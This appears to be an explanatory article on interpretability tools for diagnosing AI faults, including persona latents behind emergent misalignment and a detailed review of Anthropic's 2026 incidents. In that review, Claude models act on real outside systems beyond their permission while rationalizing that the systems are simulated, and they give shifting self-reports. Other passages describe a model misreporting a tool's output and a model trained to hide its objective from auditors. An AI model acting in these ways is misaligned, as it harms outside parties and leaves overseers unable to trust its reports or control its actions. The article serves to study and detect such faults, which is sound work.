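| Suppress component A | 10% | 20% |
| Suppress component B | 40% | 5% |

Given the last row, the two faults probably depend on at least partly separate components. The other rows alone could mean that any disturbance reduces flattery first. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites work arguing that even double dissociations can be unreliable, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

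### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can locate important activity but can't show what it represents. Each number in a layer's activations usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express these numbers as a combination of components, called latents, and to rebuild the original numbers from them. It is called sparse because only a few latents are active at once.

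OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 can be active on any one token. It learned them from the activity of the model's middle layer on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each latent has a direction in the model's activity, so the activations at a token are approximately

*s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*₆₄*d*₆₄,

where each *d* is a latent's direction and each *s* is how active that latent is.

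Researchers label a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can also steer with it, which means adding a positive or negative multiple of its direction to the activations while the model generates text. Steering tests whether the latent affects behavior, but it can't confirm that the label is right.

### What bad advice changed inside GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is a good subject for this method because the narrow training data don't obviously explain the broad misbehavior. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

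Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers. They trained copies of the model on about 6,000 of these answers each, in fields such as health, law and programming, and scored the copies' replies to 44 open-ended questions for malicious intent or unethical advice.

First, they measured how much each latent's average activity on these questions rose after the training, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. Second, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the strongest one that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. They then studied the ten latents with the largest effects.

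The most powerful latent was number 10 in the ranking, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" latent and OpenAI's blog post calls the "misaligned persona" latent. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a villain in fan fiction. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Adding it to the original model produced replies in the style of a cartoon villain, such as a request for "unlimited control over the lives of all people" when the model was offered one wish.

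Subtracting the latent from the badly trained models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The latent therefore contributed to the misalignment in both models, but other components must also have contributed in the legal model. Six of the other nine latents had some connection to sarcasm or satire.

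Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the training answers more probable, and the model also picks up those characters' other habits. The steering results fit this account. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire latent could increase factual errors. If the satire latent also left illegal recommendations unchanged, the two results would form a double dissociation.

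The toxic persona latent also helped distinguish two causes of similar behavior that someone comparing only misalignment scores could have treated as one problem. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers sometimes made its replies look misaligned too, but the latent was mostly inactive, and the misaligned replies appeared together with incoherent ones. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect.

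The latent could also be used to detect a change before the behavior appeared. When just 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

The researchers acknowledge that these results come from favorable conditions. They already knew what behavior to look for, it appeared often, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. They also selected the latents and measured their effects on the same 44 questions. Picking the best ten of 1,000 latents this way tends to exaggerate their effects, although the researchers later tested them on a wider set of prompts.

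### Helpful latents that weakened

A search for latents that became more active can miss a fault caused partly by other latents becoming less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after the same kind of training. Many of those that could reverse the misalignment related to answering questions or giving advice.

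The latent that fell the most is also the most active latent on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence stayed below 1%. Every other latent that reduced misalignment also increased incoherence.

However, suppressing these latents in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, in contrast to the persona latents that drive the misbehavior. The difference matters for diagnosis because a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as with aspirin and headaches.

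### Estimating what each latent contributed

The first step of the two-step comparison has a weakness, because a latent's activity can change a lot without affecting the behavior. For example, training on bad car advice might strengthen latents for engines and brakes. A latent that changes only slightly could matter more and still miss the top 1,000. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

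Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents by their estimated effect on an answer, using only the misbehaving model. Ideally, they would set each latent's activity to its average and see how much less probable the bad answer became. But that would take a separate run for each of about two million latents, so they approximate the result with a first-order formula:

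δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *a* is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, *ā* is their average over many prompts, and *d* is the latent's direction. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on the bad answer would change if the activations changed slightly. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products, which measures how far one points along the other. A high δ means that returning the latent to its average would probably make the bad answer less likely.

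The formula gives a high score only to a latent that is unusually active and also influences the answer, as in these invented cases.

| Latent | *g* · *d* | (*a* − *ā*) · *d* | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active, no influence on the answer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Could influence the answer, but at its average | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Active and influential | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

Comparing activity alone could rank the first latent highest. The second latent could cause the behavior but didn't this time.

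To focus on the misbehavior, the researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the scores for a good answer to the same prompt, and average the differences over many such pairs. The approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the latent's current activity and its average, so they use steering as a separate check.

They tried the attribution method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. For each model, they compared the 100 latents ranked highest by attribution with the 100 ranked highest by change in activity. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model toward or away from the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

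The same latent ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It is most active on long, heated political arguments, and the researchers call it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. The two faults may share a mechanism, but a latent that makes all writing more extreme could also worsen many faults without being the main cause of any. To help tell which explanation is right, researchers could suppress the latent in each misbehaving model and compare the drop in misbehavior with the drop from suppressing other highly ranked latents.

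### Why finding the place may not show where to fix it

Finding where a fault lies in a model may not show where to repair it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, then replaced it with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in a single layer. Edits to layer 6 did not work better for facts that tracing found there. The correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to that layer and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13.

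The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The team then tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%. ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so the choice among those layers made little difference to its average success. Most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest.

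The likely explanation is that a model builds up an answer over many layers, so an edit in one place can override information stored in another. In the earlier example, layers 5, 6 and 7 together gave "Seattle" 6 points. An edit to layer 3 that added 10 points for "Rome" would change the answer, even though layer 3 stored nothing about the Space Needle. An edit to layer 9 could do the same. Hase and colleagues hypothesized that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," but left this for others to test.

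They also point out that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. Their results therefore don't show that the tracing was wrong. The experiments covered only simple facts in fairly small models, so the results might not apply to misbehavior.

Later work found that the problem also arises for behavior, where it is worse in one respect. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. An established method selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Applying that method's edits to these heads worked much better than applying them to random ones (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looked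 like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

But the method used the same activity to choose the heads and derive its edits, which gave the chosen heads an advantage. When Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as training all the heads. None of the five had stood out in the original selection.

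The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection to what the model represents as true. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited place encodes the behavior. This is fair when the edit is powerful enough to work almost anywhere. Removing something the model already uses is a more limited change than teaching it a new behavior, so it should be better evidence, but researchers still need to compare it with edits in other places.

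How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing located facts were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because editing worked well across a much wider range of layers. Three localization methods closely agreed with one another in both models, so their agreement was little help in choosing which layers to edit in Dream.

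The LLaDA and GPT-J results are compatible because the LLaDA result compares layers, while the −0.13 for GPT-J comes from comparing individual facts within one layer. Tracing may sometimes identify a good layer for editing facts in general without showing which layer is best for a particular fact. An investigator who has located a component still has to test whether changing it is a good repair.

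### What brain lesions teach about location

Similarly, a brain lesion can impair distant regions that are themselves intact, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* describes this as a consequence of how closely brain regions work together. In a language model, each layer depends on the layers before it, so damage to layer 3 can prevent layer 20 from working. When Jeong disturbed parts of a small Google model, it stopped naming Paris as the capital of France. Those parts may have held the fact, or they may only have supplied something that other parts needed to retrieve it.

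Damage in different places can also cause the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia, which can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the region best known for memory. Researchers now often look for a network that connects the different lesions. Similarly, the five heads that Wang and Veitch found may all affect the same later computation. That computation would be a better candidate for the mechanism than any single head.

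Brain scans show that a region is active during a task but not that it causes the behavior, because the region may be active in response to the behavior. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* contrasts these correlations with new brain lesions, which can link a damaged place causally to a symptom. A model's internal activity can also be a response to its behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer as 491, activity associated with deception appeared just after it wrote the number, so that activity can't have caused the misreport.

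Models are better subjects for lesion studies than people in some ways. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, researchers can sometimes infer that a region is necessary if the effect of damaging it doesn't change over time or vary between people. A model's weights don't heal, and its copies are identical. But the inference can still fail if another component can do the same job, or if the effect depends on the situation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* notes that lesion research has mainly disturbed one element at a time. That method would miss all three layers in the Seattle example, but investigators can avoid this by disturbing components in combination.

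### Narrow training is unusually easy to read

Researchers often test these tools on model organisms, which they usually create by fine-tuning a model on a small, specialized dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that this training leaves traces much easier to detect than those of ordinary training.

Researchers ran 33 model organisms and their original versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences revealed its subject. Adding these differences to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

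The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each model organism had learned. With this information and up to five test prompts, the agent identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the information did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces probably exist because all the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common. A model trained only on texts about baking can reduce its loss by making text about baking slightly more likely in every context. When the researchers removed this constant influence, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they examined did better on ordinary text.

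The broader training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. Mixing ordinary text into the training set also hid most of the evidence. With equal amounts of ordinary and specialized text, the agents on average no longer identified the aim of the training. The extra text also made some models learn the intended false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction in evidence.

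A tool that finds the fault in a narrowly trained model could therefore fail on a commercial one, and auditing benchmarks that use narrowly trained models may overstate investigators' ability. The search for persona latents also involved brief, narrow training. A fault like OpenAI's goblins, which came from one reward among many, would probably be harder to find because training would have changed the model's activity in many other ways at the same time.

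### How to report a located component

A report should state what the test showed about the component. "Suppressing it reduces the behavior" is a different claim from "adding it produces the behavior", and neither means "this is the best place to edit". The report should also cover the following:

1. **A control model.** Wang and colleagues also trained models on correct advice in the same fields. If a latent becomes just as active in those models, it probably reflects the subject of the training and not the fault.
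2. **A fair random baseline.** Other components should get the same effort as the suspected one, including the best edit available for each. Random directions are often too easy to beat, because a model may ignore most of them. Minder and colleagues instead used differences between activations that the model had produced at random points in ordinary chats.
3. **Effects on other behavior.** Steering can be what OpenAI calls a "blunt instrument", and a model that writes nonsense will also stop giving harmful advice. The report should give rates of incoherence, along with scores on unrelated tasks.
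4. **New prompts.** The prompts that measure a component's effect should be different from the ones that helped to select it.
5. **A second method that could fail for different reasons.** Changing the prompt or retraining the model is a better check than another tool that reads the same activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used prompt changes, among other methods, to check a tool that translates activations into sentences.

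An invented report might read: "Suppressing latent 412 reduced flattery from 40% to 12% on 500 new prompts. Suppressing 50 equally active latents one at a time reduced it to 37% on average, and to 31% at best. Math scores and refusals did not change. Rewording the prompts to make latent 412 less active reduced flattery to 18%." This would be good evidence that the latent contributes to flattery, but not that it is the only cause or that suppressing it is the best repair.

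### Interpretability in late 2026

The teams that develop these tools now focus less on explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward solving practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they work together. It now concentrates on work that could affect safety within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behavior.

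Investigators may not be able to rely on the chain of thought for much longer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators of such models will have to get more of their hypotheses from internal activity, where finding a plausible label is much easier than establishing a cause.

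## Anthropic's investigation of its 2026 security-test incidents

During misconfigured security tests in 2026, several Claude models took harmful actions on real outside systems. Anthropic published an explanation within a week of finding the incidents and revised it six weeks later. Because both accounts are public, outsiders can see what the first one got wrong and which evidence led to the revision.

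### The July explanation

OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on July 21. Anthropic began searching its own security-test transcripts two days later and had found three incidents by the next day. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left a connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). On this account, the models thought that everything they could reach was a simulated part of the exercise.

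The same post contained evidence against this account. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself out of the concern. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Before Anthropic revised its conclusion, the news site Forkast wrote that the published data showed "a more complicated story".

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that an in-depth analysis was under way. According to TechSpot, the company still blamed a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

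### The September revision

On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still identified the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but it also identified two forms of misalignment in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said the first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

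This was a mild case of premature closure. Anthropic's mistake was to present as established that the models believed they were in a simulation, although it described the July post as its current understanding and kept investigating. A model that sincerely believed this would say so, but so would a model making excuses, so the statement did little to distinguish between them. Anthropic could have disclosed the incidents just as quickly by reporting only the finding that the models took these actions while usually describing the systems as part of the exercise.

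Anthropic's own interests, as well as time pressure, may have influenced the investigation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that the company involved has the fastest access to the evidence, but also strong financial and reputational reasons to settle on a coherent story. A misconfigured test is a more comfortable explanation for a company than a flaw in its product. No public evidence shows that these interests affected Anthropic's judgment, and the company itself published the less flattering explanation.

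The hurry also affected the search for incidents. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents, which missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They included a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

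After the revision, *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) still called the misconfiguration the "root cause" of all four incidents, though it also pointed to flawed reasoning by the models. The harm could not have happened without the open connection, but the connection doesn't explain why models continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* described the September account as contradicting the July one. The two accounts do contradict each other about what the models believed, but they agree about the misconfiguration.

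### Did Mythos 5 believe what it wrote?

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

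The model could therefore recognize the signs when it saw them in isolation, but the gap probably exaggerates its bias. Researchers asked the copies whether each output looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original's prompt also said it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a connection. Giving the copies that prompt without the earlier actions would show how much of the gap came from the prompt alone.

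The resampling experiments are stronger evidence because they compare the same model under different conditions. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its harmful plan and added clues that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs, the same as without the clues.

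The researchers then added a line saying outright that the system was on the public internet. After reading it, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

The results fit a model that gave too little weight to possible harm as long as it could explain away evidence that the systems were real. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it was sure they were simulated, making it doubt this should have reduced the harmful actions. The outright statement should have made little difference if the model had known they were real and didn't care. The results would also fit a model that deliberately misbehaves only when it has an excuse, but Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of reasoning dishonestly.

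Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model said they might in about 88% of answers. That rate fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was near zero when the model carried out the plan, even though evidence that the systems were real had kept accumulating. It later jumped to about 40%, after the software had replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary for the second time. These changes suggest that the answers depended heavily on what the transcript contained at the time.

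Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that its operators would not read the reply. When it conceded some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's belief. Mythos 5 may instead have had no settled belief to report.

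### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between that message and its next decision.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the decision | 90% |
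| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The effect may help explain the biased reasoning, since a model that tends to continue what it is doing has to interpret new evidence in a way that fits that course of action.

But the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction lost influence because the model had spent three turns pursuing the plan or only because three turns had passed. Researchers could check by filling those turns with unrelated, harmless work. Either way, an investigator who tests a reminder only at the end of the transcript will overestimate how well it works in a long task.

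### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's internal activity didn't match what it wrote. The main tool was the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which translates internal activations into readable text. Anthropic had used NLAs earlier to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data.

An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. If *h* is the original list of numbers and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

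‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text, because an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense. In the finished NLAs, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

NLAs can reveal things that other tools miss. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one.

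However, training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and such descriptions can still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest even if his glass holds sparkling water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which similar descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simpler tools were better at classifying what those activations represented.

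False details are easier to spot when they concern the prompt than when they concern the model's beliefs. For example, given a passage about a Korean dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training continued. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that the rate rose in three families of open models, although the descriptions also became more useful for predicting behavior.

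In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, or 19%, the NLA text indicated that the environment was real. The 19% doesn't measure how confident the model was that the environment was real, because NLA readings aren't calibrated that way. There is also no comparison rate from an actual simulation, where any such reading would be a false alarm. Some readings may not be about whether the environment was simulated, since "the network is real" could just mean that the network works.

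Anthropic's second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the usual activity before a given word. It detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in control sentences. This is consistent with unspoken doubt, but the difference is small.

The NLA text also consistently described 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless as rationalizations. Anthropic acknowledges that the NLA may just have described the text, since the model was arguing that its actions were harmless. Anthropic concluded that the internal evidence was inconclusive by itself and only "weakly" suggested a mismatch.

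### Which methods Anthropic trusted

| Method | Main limits that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Models don't always write down what influences them. |
| Asking follow-up questions | The wording changes the answers, which may also be biased. |
| Resampling edited transcripts | Edits and simulated tool results can't fully reproduce the test, and earlier misbehavior left in the transcript may encourage more. |
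| Reading internal activity | NLAs can invent details, and the template lens gives scores only for single words. |
| Grading with AI models | People couldn't check every grade, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than absolute rates. |

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and internal readings, which depend more on technical choices. This ranking is questionable because researchers' experience doesn't make the model's account of itself more accurate, and relying on that account led to the error in July. The best evidence against the July explanation came from comparing behavior under different conditions.

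One of Anthropic's automated monitors made a similar error. When it could read Mythos 5's chain of thought, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. This is a good reason to have one investigator read only the actions, at least at first. But removing the reasoning can also hide a problem. The monitor probably wouldn't have caught the incident involving an internal research model if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

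### The search for an origin in training

Anthropic next tried to find out where the biased reasoning came from. It ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios and had an AI grader score their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, but several older models scored worse than Mythos 5.

These scores suggest that biased reasoning wasn't the only thing that made Mythos 5 unusual. Opus 4.6 had a worse score, yet it did something severely harmful in only 21% of runs in a separate simulation based on the incidents, compared with 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% and 33% for the two newer models. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but Mythos 5 may also have been more reckless than Opus 4.6. Another weakness of the simulation is that the newer models did severe harm only after correctly concluding that the environment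 was fake.

Anthropic also searched the records of reinforcement learning. Mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage and 2.0% late in it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made them unsolvable. This behavior also became less common during training.

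If the rewards had been reinforcing these habits, the rates should have risen. Anthropic therefore concluded that reinforcement learning did not seem to encourage biased reasoning directly, and it found no single cause.

The rates don't completely rule out this stage of training as a cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model could learn to assume that any environment it is unsure about is also a simulation. It could then apply that assumption to a real system, even if it rarely made bad excuses during training. The tendency may also have come from pretraining or an earlier part of post-training, since the rates were higher early on.

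Anthropic had more success finding something that helped. Some of its training environments teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

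After the incidents, researchers compared Mythos 5 with a copy trained on a broader set of these environments. Both came from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Copy trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

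But a treatment that helps doesn't show where a fault came from. Rewarding a model for accepting failure could reduce its excuses whether it had learned to make them from flawed tasks, pretraining text or rewards for persistence. To test whether the flawed tasks were the origin, Anthropic would have to train a copy of the model without them and see whether biased reasoning became less common.

The comparison supports a narrower claim, that Mythos 5 would probably have reasoned better if Anthropic had used more of these environments. However, the released version had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might discourage a model from stopping to check its permissions. If the copy lacked that penalty, its absence could explain some of the improvement. Training several copies of each kind would show how much the scores vary by chance.

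### Different faults in the other models

The tests contained the same kind of misconfiguration in all four incidents, but the models didn't all go wrong in the same way.

| Model | What it appeared to think | What stopped or reduced the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated. | An outright statement that they were real, or a very recent reminder of the scope |
| Internal research model | The systems were simulated, which it had investigated and got wrong. | Recognizing that they were real, or having a legitimate way to give up |
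| Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise. | A notice that it had no permission |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The systems were part of the exercise. | Not tested |

Opus 4.7's main fault was failing to check whether it had permission. When researchers questioned it at various points, it called the target a real company in 89% of answers and said it was authorized in 75%. When they asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that it had no authorization. Adding evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on its behavior. It engaged the target in 69% of reruns without the added evidence and 67% with it. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of those reruns involved only reading. An explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

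The instructions probably contributed too, because no prompt specified which systems were in scope. Clearly telling the models that the internet was real might have stopped Mythos 5, but would have done little to stop Opus 4.7, which had already identified it as real.

The internal research model examined the question of realism more closely. It tested whether the internet was real but misread the results. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw each item alone put the figure at 66%. When researchers later asked the model about bias, it always reported at least some. When they gave it a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its assigned target. The lack of such an option therefore seems to have been an important part of the trigger.

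This model eventually recognized a real company and stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic had noted that only the newest of the three models did so, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it instead kept making the same judgment, it might never have stopped. The original outcome was probably lucky, which a single transcript couldn't have shown.

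The NLA evidence for this model included a control, which the Mythos 5 analysis lacked. In 210 answers, the model said it would not act against real targets but then continued its task. The NLA consistently described 10 of these as rationalizations, but none of the control answers, in which the model acknowledged the truth and stopped. The control may be weak, because if it included only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, an NLA with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged none of them about half the time.

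Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely. The model never described its environment as simulated. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, mainly because the model tried to stop.

### METR's review

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

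METR has published two other reports on Anthropic since the September assessment, but neither reviews the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similar redactions in the incident review would make it hard for outsiders to judge METR's diagnosis.

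According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what motives drove the behavior and how training and deployment produced those motives. Anthropic has released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can examine its account of the model's reasoning. They can't check Anthropic's search for the behavior's origin without the training records and checkpoints.

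## How often investigators find the true cause

Researchers measure investigators' accuracy on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted fault, because investigators have no equivalent of an autopsy to confirm a diagnosis. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

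Anthropic built its best-known case from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training it in two stages. In the first, the pretraining text included documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second, Anthropic taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

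The resulting model had dozens of odd habits, all because it did whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Investigators had to find that explanation to win.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages through the API, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

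One technique used a language model's ability to write any part of a conversation, including the user's messages. Anthropic had trained this model to keep its objective secret when replying as the assistant but not when writing as the user, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also found sparse autoencoder latents that became active when the model's computation involved its objective, even during innocuous requests.

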